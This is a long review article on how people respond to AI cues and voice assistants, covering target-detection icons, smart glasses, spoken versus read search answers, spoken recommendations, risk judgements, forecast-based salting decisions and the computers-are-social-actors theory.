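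People in the false-alarm group also spent less time on each scene as the icons became less accurate. Monfort and colleagues think they gave up and clicked on marked objects without much thought. This seems to conflict with Yeh's finding that an unreliable cue widens attention, but Yeh's cues were always at least 75% accurate and the participants were military personnel. At the lowest setting in Monfort's study, three in four icons were over houses, and some participants were working online for three dollars. Doubt may make people more careful as long as the cue is still worth checking. Monfort and colleagues also used an ordinary screen, so their results concern marks laid over a scene, not headsets specifically.

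The two groups rated their trust in the icons about equally, though one performed far worse. This matters in practice because some target detectors under development will let soldiers set the sensitivity themselves. A soldier who fears missing a tank will probably turn it up. The detector would then miss fewer tanks but raise more false alarms, and this evidence suggests the soldier would miss more tanks as a result. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting the setting or training soldiers beforehand.

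### From target cues to smart glasses

Consumer glasses with AI assistants bring similar advice to the general public. Gao and colleagues review 163 papers on smart glasses, 103 of them from 2024 or later, and list proactive assistance under human control as one of seven research directions. They treat reliability as a constraint on everyday use, along with energy, privacy and delay.

The experiments on target cues are a reasonable guide to what might happen when such glasses label an object or point to a shelf, but they don't test it directly. The experimenters scripted the errors, and the participants with imperfect cues had been warned or had practised with bad ones, whereas wearers usually don't know how often their assistant is wrong. Real errors are also likely to bunch together. Warden and colleagues list poor lighting and cluttered scenes among the causes of machine-vision errors.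 Wearers can see least in these conditions and, judging by Yeh's dissertation and the results for distant tanks, will rely on the cue most. Warden and colleagues call for repeating the work with live machine-vision cues.

Monfort and colleagues' result applies most directly to glasses that mark whatever they detect without being asked. Such glasses will produce false alarms, and people in the study did worse with false alarms than with no cues. Glasses that speak or draw a marker only on request will mostly fail by omission, which people coped with well. Both predictions are extrapolations from a desktop task with drawn tanks. A direct test would give wearers the same right and wrong advice on their glasses and on a phone, and measure how often they followed it and what else they failed to see.

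Glasses without a display cannot draw an arrow at all, and their wearers have to go by what they hear.

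## Search answers read aloud by a smart speaker

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, that answers questions aloud. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, who audited Alexa's answers about the news, cite a 2019 survey of more than 800 smart speaker owners in which 74% said they relied on voice assistants for general questions and 42% said they often sought news. A search engine shows a list of results that people can compare, but a smart speaker usually reads out a single answer, often without naming its source.

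### The same answers, read and heard

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, tested whether people find an answer more credible when they hear it than when they read it. They ran the same preregistered experiment twice, with 399 and then 398 people living in Germany. They told participants the results came from a new search engine or smart speaker called Yoursearch. One group read six answers, each laid out like a snippet on a results page. The other group heard recordings of an Alexa voice reading the same texts.

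The questions covered health (such as the dangers of e-cigarettes), plain facts (such as the number of bones in the body) and what to do in some situation. Three of the six answers were correct and three contained false information, including advice to feed a wolf. Each answer cited a credible source (a public authority or public broadcaster), a weak one (a commercial site, lifestyle magazine or question-and-answer portal) or none, chosen at random. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it.

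Listeners rated the answers as slightly more credible than readers did, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would give a higher average rating than a randomly chosen reader about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the channel made no difference.

The channel also affected how much people marked down false answers. The table shows the ratings implied by Gaiser and Utz's statistical model because some of the averages in the paper don't match the model.

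| | Experiment 1, read | Experiment 1, heard | Experiment 2, read | Experiment 2, heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 5.73 | 5.85 | 5.75 | 5.86 |
| False answers | 5.16 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 5.55 |
| Drop for false content | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The bottom row shows discernment, measured with ratings. It was more than a third smaller for listeners in both experiments. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference between the channels ran from 0.05 to 0.36 points in the first experiment and from 0.04 to 0.34 in the second. But Gaiser and Utz treated the channel's effect as an open question in the first experiment and registered it as a prediction before the second, so the second result confirms the loss.

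Hearing answers instead of reading them mainly made the false ones more credible. Ratings of false answers rose by about 0.3 points, while those of true answers rose by about 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Readers also judged false answers poorly, rating them more than 5 out of 7, as rereading doesn't help someone who doesn't know the subject.

Gaiser and Utz also expected people who cared more about a topic to be better at telling true answers from false ones. They found the opposite, and suggest that these people may have skimmed because they thought they knew the subject. After each answer, participants rated how relevant the information was to their lives, so it is also possible that some called an answer irrelevant because they disbelieved it.

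### Answers that name no source

In the first experiment, listeners rated answers with no source at 5.79, the same as answers with a credible source. Readers rated unsourced answers at 5.34, about the same as answers from a weak source (5.35) and below those from a credible one (5.65). The effect of the source differed significantly between listeners and readers (p < 0.001).

In the second experiment, listeners again rated unsourced answers about as highly as credibly sourced ones (5.92 and 5.83). But according to the printed averages, readers no longer marked down unsourced answers, and the overall test of the interaction between channel and sourcing was not significant (p = 0.17). The paper's table of estimates still shows a significant difference between the channels for unsourced answers (p = 0.006), which is hard to reconcile with the overall test. The evidence that voice weakens people's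 response to false content is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes how they respond to a missing source.

Listeners rated answers from a weak source about 0.4 points lower than answers from a credible one, so they did take in the source when they heard it named. Gaiser and Utz think people have learned to watch for source cues but don't notice when a spoken answer leaves them out. Habit could also explain this, because a search result without a web address looks odd, while smart speakers usually don't name their sources. On these ratings, a speaker company would gain credibility by not naming its weak sources.

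An answer can name a source that does not support it. Biswas and Lin stress this about chatbots, which can generate a claim and also name an authority for it. VERA Files' *Amazon's Alexa has been attributing false information to fact checkers* reports that when the fact-checking organisation's staff asked Alexa whether *The Simpsons* had predicted the mpox outbreak, it said yes and credited the news site Rappler, among others. Several fact-checkers had debunked the claim.

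### Why a heard answer might seem more credible

Gaiser and Utz started from the MAIN model, which the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed in 2008. The name stands for four features of a medium: modality (the form in which it presents information), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity (how far it responds to the user) and navigability (how the user moves around in it). In Sundar's account, each feature can trigger heuristics, rules of thumb that people use to judge credibility without examining the content closely.

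According to the realism heuristic, people tend to trust a medium more when it resembles the real world, and a spoken exchange resembles ordinary life more than a page of text does. But when Sundar and colleagues tested messages in a chat app in 2021, people found video more credible than text or audio, and audio no more credible than text.

Anthropomorphism is a related explanation. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2009 experiment in which human-like voices made a shopping adviser more credible by giving people a sense of company. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), people rated a chatbot's information as more accurate when they both read and heard its text than when they only read it.

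Listeners have to hold a spoken answer in memory because they cannot glance back at it, so they are more likely to miss errors. Sundar's distraction heuristic predicts something similar, since a new or rich experience may leave people less attention for the content. But the evidence on mental load is mixed. Spoken instructions can reduce mental effort in learning, and one conference paper found that people processed messages from a voice assistant more thoroughly than messages from a text-based one.

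If spoken answers are more credible because the voice seems real or human, ratings of true and false answers should both rise, whereas if they are just harder to check, only ratings of false answers should rise. The results fit the second explanation better but are not conclusive. True answers already scored close to 6 out of 7, and many participants probably gave them a 6 or 7, so a voice that made every answer more credible had less room to raise their ratings. Gaiser and Utz did not measure load, anthropomorphism or rereading. They also changed the supposed device along with the channel, so some of the effect may come from what people think of smart speakers and search engines.

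The MAIN model doesn't show which explanation is right, because it includes several heuristics that can operate at once. Gaiser and Utz also could not use it to firmly predict the direction of the effect, since earlier studies had found text more credible in some cases and sound or video more credible in others.

Other experiments suggest that listening matters even when the voice is human. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar gave 89 Americans trivia questions and warned them that some contained a mistake, such as naming Moses instead of Noah as the man who filled the Ark. Participants spotted 53% of the faulty questions when they read them and 43% when they heard them in a recorded human voice. Geipel and Keysar argue that people learn speech early and use it casually, so listening prompts quick, intuitive answers, while reading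 prompts analysis. A simpler possible explanation is that readers could go over a question again before moving on.

Listening can also shift judgements that have no right answer. Leeds University Business School's *Alexa, does listening to you change my risk perception?* describes an experiment in which people heard or read descriptions of five new technologies, including nanotechnology in food packaging. Listeners were more likely than readers to think that the benefits outweighed the risks.

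In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of AI answers from 1 to 100, either as text or in a synthetic voice. Listeners had to hear each answer once in full and could then replay it as often as they liked, which should reduce the load on memory. They gave ratings about six points higher than readers did. When listeners preferred one answer of a pair, they rated it 28 points above the other on average, compared with 42 points for readers. The two groups preferred the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would produce, although they agreed more often when one answer was a clear winner.

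Listeners agreed with one another about as well as readers did, so careless rating alone does not explain the difference. The experiment did not test whether people could tell true answers from false ones, because the answers were not designed to be true or false. But it raises the possibility that people spread their ratings less after listening, whatever they are judging, which could explain part of the narrower gap between true and false answers in Gaiser and Utz's data.

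### One Alexa voice, and a comparison with ChatGPT and Wikipedia

Gaiser and Utz used a single Alexa voice and did not describe its sex, age or accent. They acknowledge that some participants may have known it from home. Their result therefore concerns only one voice, and other studies suggest that the voice can affect whether people believe what they hear. *The Influence of Voice Similarity on Cognitive Processes*, a Tübingen dissertation, reports that people judged false trivia to be true more often when they encountered it twice and in a voice similar to their own, though the effects were subtle. In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, an experiment with 401 people, a voice assistant gave misinformation about COVID-19. Among participants who had customised its voice, those who felt it resembled them found it more credible. However, automatically matching the assistant's personality to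 the user's could make people resist the information.

The best answer to the objection is *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024). Utz was on this team too, so the work is not fully independent, but the participants were British and the answers were in English. The study also added a third condition, so that participants either read an answer on what looked like a Wikipedia page, watched a recording of ChatGPT typing it, or watched a video of Alexa speaking it, with the same wording each time.

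Each participant judged six answers, half of them accurate. The answer on each topic was accurate for half of the participants and inaccurate for the other half, so differences between topics could not be mistaken for an ability to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The inaccurate answers contained two to four errors, some of which were contradictions that people could catch without knowing the subject. One answer advised making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. Another listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80% of patients don't have them, as Utz mentions in *Hearing or Reading*, a short article for general readers.

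Anderl and colleagues' first experiment had 556 participants and their second had 666, after excluding people who had looked up answers online. The second used only four of the topics and removed the brand names for half of the participants. In both experiments, people found the voice more credible than the encyclopedia page and were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones with the voice.

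| Discernment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopedia page | Lower with voice (p < 0.001) | Lower with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice and chat-style text | Lower with voice (p = 0.02) | No detectable difference (p = 0.665) |
| Chat-style text and encyclopedia page | No detectable difference (p = 0.212) | Lower with chat-style text (p = 0.029) |

Anderl and colleagues conclude that hearing an answer and getting it in conversational form each reduce discernment. Chat-style text is conversational but not spoken, so it should fall between the voice and the page. The results are compatible with that order, but neither experiment detected both the difference between voice and chat and the difference between chat and page. Both experiments did find a difference between the voice and the page, but that comparison can't separate the effect of hearing an answer from the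 effect of its conversational form.

Removing the brand names made no detectable difference. So the effect does not depend on Alexa's reputation or on one German voice, although neither team compared several voices. The size of the effect is harder to compare across the two papers, because Anderl and colleagues describe their credibility scale as having seven points in one place and as running from 1 to 5 in another.

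They also measured some of what Gaiser and Utz could only guess at. Participants found speech a little harder to follow than either kind of text, but reported about the same mental effort in all three conditions. This gives little support to the idea that listeners were overloaded, though people can miss a contradiction without feeling strain. People also tend to believe what is easy to follow, so the voice should have seemed less credible, and something else must have outweighed this effect.

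One possible explanation is that people felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. This feeling was stronger with Alexa and ChatGPT than with the page, and people who felt it more found the answers more credible. But it was no stronger with Alexa than with ChatGPT, so it cannot explain why the voice did worse than the chat-style text in the first experiment. Anderl and colleagues asked about these impressions only once, at the end, and did not manipulate them, so the links are correlations.

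Utz's article combines the two main explanations, that a voice has a social effect on listeners and that speech is hard to go back over. It overstates the effect when it describes false information as "far more credible" if a voice assistant reads it out. In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, the difference in credibility for false answers was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

In both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments, participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, but they rated the particular answers they got from a voice assistant or chatbot as more credible than those from an encyclopedia. A survey of general trust in these sources would have wrongly predicted those ratings.

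### From the experiment to the living room

According to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), Gaiser's doctoral dissertation, defended in March 2026, examined how purely spoken presentation, limited interactivity and certain features of language affect credibility. The dissertation reports that people like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers. Gaiser suggests that interactive functions for verifying answers could help, but warns that they work only if people use them instead of accepting what they first hear.

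In some ways, ordinary use probably makes discernment worse than these experiments suggest. Participants had nothing to do but listen, while owners often ask questions when they are busy with something else. The text group in Gaiser and Utz's experiments saw one snippet instead of a page of competing results, so it lacked one of the main advantages of a real search engine. Half of the answers were wrong, which gave people reason to be suspicious. The soldiers and students who searched for targets with the help of arrows looked more widely once an arrow had failed, but someone whose speaker is nearly always right gets few such warnings.

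Some voice assistants give fewer false answers than others. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, found that the voice versions of ChatGPT and Gemini produced false claims about half the time when testers deliberately asked for them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, the rate was 5% for each with neutral questions, and Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, repeated none of the false claims. The audit used known falsehoods, so its results are not error rates for everyday questions.

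Besides collecting ratings, Anderl and colleagues recorded whether participants looked answers up. About 7% admitted doing so, with no detectable difference between listeners and readers. Neither team asked anyone to act on an answer, and a person who rates the advice to feed a wolf at 5.5 out of 7 might still not follow it.

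## Recommendations and forecasts heard instead of read

Marketing researchers have tested whether people make different choices when they hear a recommendation instead of reading it.

### People follow spoken recommendations more often

*The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2023) reports five online experiments with 6,103 adults. Participants were more likely to follow a recommendation they heard than one they read, whether the voice was human or automated and whether the choice was hypothetical or real. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023), an article from Stanford's business school, describes the effect as small but consistent and lists brownies, blenders and beer among the products.

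The poster *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* gives effect sizes for an earlier set of experiments by the same researchers. The table converts the poster's coefficients into odds ratios, on the assumption that they come from an ordinary logistic regression. The last column illustrates the effect by showing the share of listeners who would follow a recommendation if half of readers did.

| What participants chose | Participants | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Listeners who follow, if 50% of readers do |
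|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three products, speech or text | 396 | 0.631 | 1.9 | 65% |
| One of three products, speech or handwriting | 724 | 1.103 | 3.0 | 75% |
| One of two word games, which they then played | 778 | 0.382 | 1.5 | 59% |

Of the three, only the word games involved a real choice, and they produced the smallest effect. People thought the handwritten recommendations came from a more human source than the spoken ones, but they followed the spoken ones more. So the voice was probably persuasive for a reason other than making the source seem like a person.

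In a fourth experiment on the poster, 592 people heard or read headlines about bad events in various places. Listeners rated the places as less appealing to visit (p = 0.029), but they did not believe the headlines any more than readers did. The evidence is modest and comes from ratings rather than behavior, but it suggests that a channel can change how people respond to information without changing how much they believe it.

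These experiments can't show whether speech makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. No choice of beer is wrong, so following the recommendation more often does not count as over-reliance. Someone who hears "try the pale ale" also has little else to go on. Mariadassou told Reese that companies that now pay for a high place in Google's written results might do well to focus on spoken ones. If they did, listeners would follow more paid recommendations, whatever the quality of the product.

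### Why words that disappear might persuade more

Mariadassou and her colleagues attribute part of the effect to urgency. Spoken words are gone once they are said, and they think this gives people a stronger wish to settle the matter at once, which psychologists call a need for closure. To test this, they showed people a written recommendation whose words each disappeared shortly after appearing. These people were as likely to follow it as people who heard the recommendation.

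This is good evidence that the effect does not need a voice, but weaker evidence that urgency causes it. People can't reread disappearing text or compare it with the alternatives, so an explanation based on memory would predict the same result.

People may also pay closer attention to words they will hear only once. In ten online studies with 17,620 participants, summarised by the American Marketing Association, people who could not view content again thought they were more likely to fail to take it in, and they put more effort into it, for example by looking at it for longer. If the same is true of speech, listeners might follow a recommendation more because they processed it more thoroughly.

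The three explanations lead to different predictions about bad advice. If listeners are in a hurry to decide, they should follow both good and bad advice more often. If they can't check the advice, they should mainly miss errors, and if they are concentrating more, they should catch more of them. Gaiser and Utz found that listeners were worse than readers at telling true answers from false ones, which counts against extra concentration, although the study measured belief, not choice.

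Levav does not expect the effect to last long after the message. The recommendations were short and simple, and people chose immediately after hearing them. A long spoken explanation or a decision made a week later might produce a different result.

### Options are harder to compare by ear

Munz and Morwitz (2020) proposed the memory explanation in *Not-so Easy Listening*, a working paper that reports fifteen experiments on voice shopping. They found that people have more trouble processing options they hear than options they read, mainly because it is harder to compare options from memory. Listeners therefore distinguish less well between the options. They are more likely than readers to choose the recommended option, but also more likely to put off choosing.

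The second effect makes reliance harder to measure, because a person who puts off a choice neither follows nor rejects the recommendation. Suppose that 40 of 100 readers take the recommended item, 50 take another and 10 decide later, while the figures for 100 listeners are 45, 35 and 20. Listeners then take the recommended item more often than readers by five percentage points if everyone is counted, but by twelve (56% against 44%) if only people who chose an item are counted. An experiment that makes everyone choose can't show how many would rather have waited.

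In their explanation, Munz and Morwitz distinguish descriptions that make sense on their own, such as "brand new" or "recommended", from those that need a comparison. Few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they learn that another has 10,000. Someone judging dictionaries one at a time may therefore prefer a new one with 10,000 entries to a worn one with 20,000, but switch when they see both together. They found such reversals less often when people heard the options, because listeners benefit less from having both available.

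*When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz's November 2025 essay for Bocconi University, describes a newer working paper by Munz and Morwitz, based on studies with more than 4,000 participants. In one study, people heard or read whether a multivitamin's ingredients met recommended benchmarks. Listeners rated a good vitamin less favorably and a bad one less harshly than readers did. Munz attributes the difference to listeners having trouble keeping the details straight.

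In the vitamin study, the ratings of good products fell and those of bad products rose, which brought them closer together. If these ratings are treated like belief in true and false answers, this is a loss of discernment. Gaiser and Utz found a slightly different pattern, in which listeners rated false answers higher but did not rate true ones lower.

In another of Munz's studies, people reordering snack bars learned that their usual product was unavailable and were offered a clearly better substitute, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to. This looks like the opposite of what Mariadassou and her colleagues found.

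The two results are compatible if listeners give more weight to what they can understand immediately. They can understand "recommended" by itself, but need a second gram count to make sense of the first. A spoken recommendation would then persuade people more through its label and less through the reasons behind it. That would make it harder to tell good recommendations from bad ones, because both carry the same label. None of these studies tested this by giving people good and bad recommendations with the reasons attached.

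The memory explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to word the offer as a comparison. When the researchers did this, for example by saying that the new bar had 10 more grams of protein than the previous choice, listeners were better able to recognise its advantages. With this wording, listeners don't have to work out the difference themselves, and the scriptwriter has more control over which differences they notice.

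### What shoppers remember from a voice assistant

In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) tested what listeners remember by asking 234 students to imagine buying a box of chocolates. Alexa or a web page offered a standard box for $20.99 and a luxury box for $34.99, with a description of the luxury flavours. Among the students who used Alexa, 51.5% chose the luxury box, compared with 35.0% of those who used the page.

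The students then answered six multiple-choice questions about the prices and the flavours. Alexa users got an average of 1.35 price questions right, compared with 2.47 for readers, but the two groups did equally well on the flavour questions (1.51). A statistical analysis linked the poorer memory for prices to the higher rate of upgrading, although the researchers did not manipulate memory.

This also fits the snack bars, whose advantages were mostly quantities, so speech worked against them. Speech favoured the chocolate upgrade because its benefits were described in vivid words and its cost was a number.

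Park and colleagues also separated hearing from conversation, which Anderl and colleagues could not do cleanly. They had 218 students order an iPad through a voice assistant, a text chatbot with the same script or a web page. Two-day delivery cost $11.75, and two-week delivery cost $2.75. Of the students who used the voice assistant, 52% chose two-day delivery, compared with 24% of those who used the chatbot and 23% of those who used the web page. In a further study, the effect appeared when people listened and answered by keyboard or mouse, but not when they read and answered aloud.

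The effect was smaller when students spent real money. They could buy a coffee for $1.50, or a coffee with a snack for $2.75, and keep the change. With the voice assistant, 74% paid for the snack, compared with 60% on the web page (p = 0.051).

Park and colleagues also had data from a video rental company on 15,585 households. In the six months after a household started using a voice assistant to rent films, it paid on average 22% more per film and rented 3% fewer films than in the six months before. Households started at different dates, which rules out a seasonal effect, but there was no comparison group that kept using the remote control. Rising film prices, or a growing interest in films that led people to try the assistant, could therefore have produced some of the difference.

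One of their results fits poorly with the memory explanation. In an experiment with 115 people, 63% chose the faster delivery when they ordered from a voice assistant, but only 40% did when a human agent read the same script over an audio call. Telling people that the agent was a trainee who might communicate badly made no detectable difference. In a second study with 191 people, participants again upgraded less often with a human agent than with Alexa, and about as often as on a web page.

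A human agent's words disappear as quickly as a machine's, so memory can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to talk to a machine because they expect it to be rigid and to misunderstand them. However, Mariadassou and her colleagues found that a human voice also made people more likely to follow recommendations. Their recommendations were one-way messages, whereas Park's participants were on a call with someone and may have felt that they could ask for a price again. Knowing how many people did so would help settle this, but the experiments did not measure it.

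### New technologies sound less risky

If the memory explanation is right, speech should matter most when people compare options. But in *Language Modality Influences Risk Perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) found an effect even when people judged one thing at a time. The Leeds University Business School article on new technologies is based on this work. In three experiments, Americans heard or read about the advantages and disadvantages of products such as vaccine strips and a nanoplastic bottle, and rated the risks and benefits from 1 to 9. The results below are the average benefit rating minus the average risk rating.

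| Experiment | Participants | Benefit minus risk, heard | Benefit minus risk, read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, new technologies | 202 | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| 2, new technologies | 389 | 2.03 | 1.50 |
| 3, new technologies | 393 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| 3, familiar technologies | 393 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The familiar technologies were nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food. People already have settled feelings about these, and the channel made no difference. Geipel and colleagues think that people judge unfamiliar technologies by the feeling a description gives them, and that hearing the description gives a more positive feeling than reading it. Listeners did report liking the new technologies more, and this accounted for much of the effect in the statistical analysis. The voices were recordings of young people, so the experiments don't show whether a synthetic voice would have the same effect.

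Geipel and colleagues thought it unlikely that listeners were overloaded. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people read about the same technologies while doing another task that taxed their memory, and the extra task did not change their feelings about the technologies. Listeners paying less attention is a more plausible explanation. Listeners in the third experiment felt less involved in the task than readers did, and they might have given the disadvantages less weight if bad news takes more effort to absorb.

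This result does not fit the vitamin study, where ratings moved towards the middle of the scale when people listened. In Geipel's experiments, listening moved the risk ratings towards the middle but the benefit ratings away from it, from 7.19 to 7.58 in the first experiment. Something besides blurred detail must be affecting the benefit ratings.

The conflict with research on news is sharper. The American Marketing Association's *Does Listening to the News vs. Reading It Change What We Remember?* describes nine experiments with 14,744 people in all. In one, people who heard a news story about a product's risks and benefits paid more attention to the risks than readers did and judged the product less safe. The researchers think that listeners can't slow the information down, so they attend to whatever is most emotionally arousing, which is usually the bad news. When the good news was more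 surprising, listeners leaned towards the positive.

That exception might explain why people in Geipel's experiments were more favourable after listening, if the benefits of an unfamiliar technology are more surprising than its risks. Nobody has tested this on the same materials. The news researchers also found that readers became as biased as listeners when they had less control over the flow of the text. This agrees with the test of disappearing words and suggests that control over the pace matters in both cases. But the direction of the bias still depends on the message, so a designer can't correct for it by making every spoken answer a little more cautious.

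### When to salt a road

Researchers can sometimes calculate the correct response to a forecast of a freezing night, which they could not do for the choices about products and technologies described so far. In *From Delays to Densities* (2024), Stokes, Sanker and colleagues presented uncertain temperature forecasts as text, charts or speech in a single voice. People trusted speech the most, but it sometimes led them to take more risk than they should.

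The same researchers repeated the task with six synthetic voices in *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024). They analysed responses from 218 people, who each decided 12 times whether to salt a road overnight. Participants started with an imaginary budget of $12,000. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below 32°F. Participants received a small bonus for the money left at the end, and never learned how their decisions turned out.

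Let *q* be the chance that the temperature falls below freezing. Salting costs $1,000 for certain, and not salting costs $3,000 × *q* on average. Salting is therefore cheaper when

3,000 × *q* > 1,000, that is, when *q* > 1/3

The forecasts were roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1°F. For an exactly normal forecast with mean *m*, the chance of freezing is Φ(32 − *m*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This chance equals one third, the threshold for salting, when 32 − *m* ≈ −0.43, or *m* ≈ 32.4°F. People should salt when the mean is below that and save their money when it is above. The exact threshold varied between 32.3 and 32.5°F because the researchers built each forecast from 100 random draws.

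| Mean of the forecast | Chance of freezing | Average cost of not salting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5°F | 69% | $2,070 | Salt |
| 32.2°F | 42% | $1,260 | Salt |
| 32.6°F | 27% | $820 | Don't salt |
| 33.0°F | 16% | $480 | Don't salt |

The second row is the misleading one, because the most likely low is above freezing but not salting costs more on average. To work this out, a listener also has to use the forecast's range with a 50% chance, which for this row would run from about 31.5 to 32.9°F. Half of the remaining chance lies below the range, so there is a 25% chance of a low under 31.5 and a 50% chance of one under 32.2. The freezing point, 32°F, is between these and closer to 32.2, which puts *q* above one third. A listener has to remember at least three numbers and a threshold to do this, while the voice goes on to the lowest and highest possible temperatures.

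One group saw only a chart of the forecast. The others got the forecast in words, as text or speech, with the same curve but no temperature axis, so they had to rely on the words. The wording was the same in both formats.

Most decisions were correct in every format. But listeners made fewer correct decisions than expected if format made no difference, and more errors of both kinds. They left the road unsalted when freezing was likely enough to justify the cost (a "risky" decision, in the researchers' terms) and salted it when freezing wasn't (a "conservative" one). Readers made more correct decisions than expected and fewer conservative errors. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.003), but the researchers seem to have counted each decision separately. One person's twelve decisions are not independent, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence somewhat.

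The average temperature at which people switched from salting to not salting did not differ reliably between formats, though listeners' average was closest to the ideal, at 0.10°F away, compared with 0.17°F for readers and 0.38°F for people who saw the chart. This average alone doesn't show that speech worked well, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Listeners were also slightly more confident in their decisions than readers, averaging 85.5 compared with 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100 (p = 0.031), even though readers made better decisions. A confident listener has less reason to replay the recording.

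Listeners could replay the forecast, but they played it only once on 69% of the decisions and twice on 22%. Only 12 participants wrote down the numbers. The replay option meant the forecast was not truly fleeting, so the problem in this experiment was partly that people often did not replay it. Listeners spent longer on each decision than readers (51 seconds compared with 36), but the recording alone took about 30 seconds.

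None of this showed in the trust ratings, which averaged 6.7 out of 10 for speech, 6.3 for text and 6.1 for the chart, with no reliable difference. Each person's trust score was the average of their ratings for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. Stokes and colleagues had expected speech to score higher, as it had in their earlier experiments, and suspect that the curve without an axis confused people.

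Decisions did not differ significantly between the six voices, three male and three female, all with American accents. An exploratory follow-up with 90 people found the same tendency towards risky decisions with a child's voice and with British, Indian and Kenyan accents.

Unlike in the product experiments, the voice in the salting task gave a forecast and no recommendation, so listeners who misjudged the risk weren't following bad advice. An assistant could spare them the arithmetic by telling them to salt. Judging by the product experiments, more of them would then follow the spoken advice, and they would find it hard to notice if the assistant had the costs wrong.

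Stokes and colleagues tried to convey uncertainty through the voice, which paused before numbers, dropped slightly in pitch, and slowed to about two-thirds of normal speed on numbers and on hedges such as "could potentially", as people tend to do when they are unsure. Listeners still made more errors than readers and felt more confident. No group heard the forecast at an even speed, so the slower delivery may have helped a little, made no difference, or made things worse by drawing attention to the single most likely temperature.

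## Politeness towards computers and the social-response theory

Shoppers in Park and colleagues' study upgraded less often with a human agent than with Alexa, so people don't respond to a talking machine exactly as they would to a person. But an influential theory holds that people apply many of the same social rules to both. Nass, Steuer and Tauber set out the theory in a 1994 conference paper, *Computers Are Social Actors*, and Reeves and Nass extended it to television and other media in *The Media Equation* (1996). If the theory is right, a voice could influence people for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

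### An automatic response that people deny

Reeves and Nass argue that people apply social rules, without noticing, to any medium that behaves a little like a person. They argue that humans evolved quick, automatic responses to language and conversational turn-taking because, for nearly all of human history, only people did these things. They think people can override these responses, but that doing so takes effort and is hard to keep up when they are tired or busy.

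In a 1992 talk, Nass still called the response anthropomorphism. In their 1996 book, Reeves and Nass reject the word because they use it for the mistaken belief that an object is human, which they think is rare. In their view, someone can know that a computer has no feelings and still try not to hurt them.

They took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and reran the experiments. By 1996 they had 35 studies of this kind.

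The theory is hard to refute, though. Reeves and Nass treat people's denials that they were polite to a computer as a sign that the politeness was unconscious, but people who had not been polite would deny it too. Nass and a colleague later added that a machine must give "enough" social cues to trigger the response. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020; CASA stands for "computers are social actors") points out that nobody has defined how many cues are enough. A researcher who finds no effect can therefore always conclude that the machine gave too few.

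### Rating a computer on its own screen

People usually answer more kindly when someone asks "How am I doing?" than when a third party asks about that person. Reeves and Nass tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way.

Twenty-two people worked at a computer that showed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and participants indicated how much they already knew about each. The experimenters told participants that the computer would choose facts to suit them, but everyone got the same ones. The computer then gave a test, showed which answers were right, and displayed a message praising its own performance. Afterwards, all participants answered the same questions rating the session, half on that computer and half on another across the room.

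People who stayed at the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, including "competent" and "friendly". Their ratings also varied less, which is consistent with politeness, because polite answers tend to be more alike than honest ones. They all used computers every day, and they all denied having been polite.

Reeves and Nass reject the explanation that people were being polite to the programmer, because those who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both. A wish to spare that person's feelings would have affected both groups.

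Reeves and Nass also repeated the theory's best-known experiment with human speech from a small speaker. People were again more polite when they answered on the same computer, but no more so than with text. This is weak evidence that speech never adds anything, because experiments with about ten people per group can detect only very large differences.

### The same experiment thirty years later

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text version with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. The table compares the results with those Nass and colleagues published for the original study. The last two rows show how much people's ratings varied, as a standard deviation.

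| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Variation, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Variation, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The original test statistic implies a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of this kind. Heyselaar found no difference, and her sample was large enough to make an effect above about 0.4 standard deviations unlikely. A small original sample could have exaggerated a modest effect or produced an apparent effect by chance.

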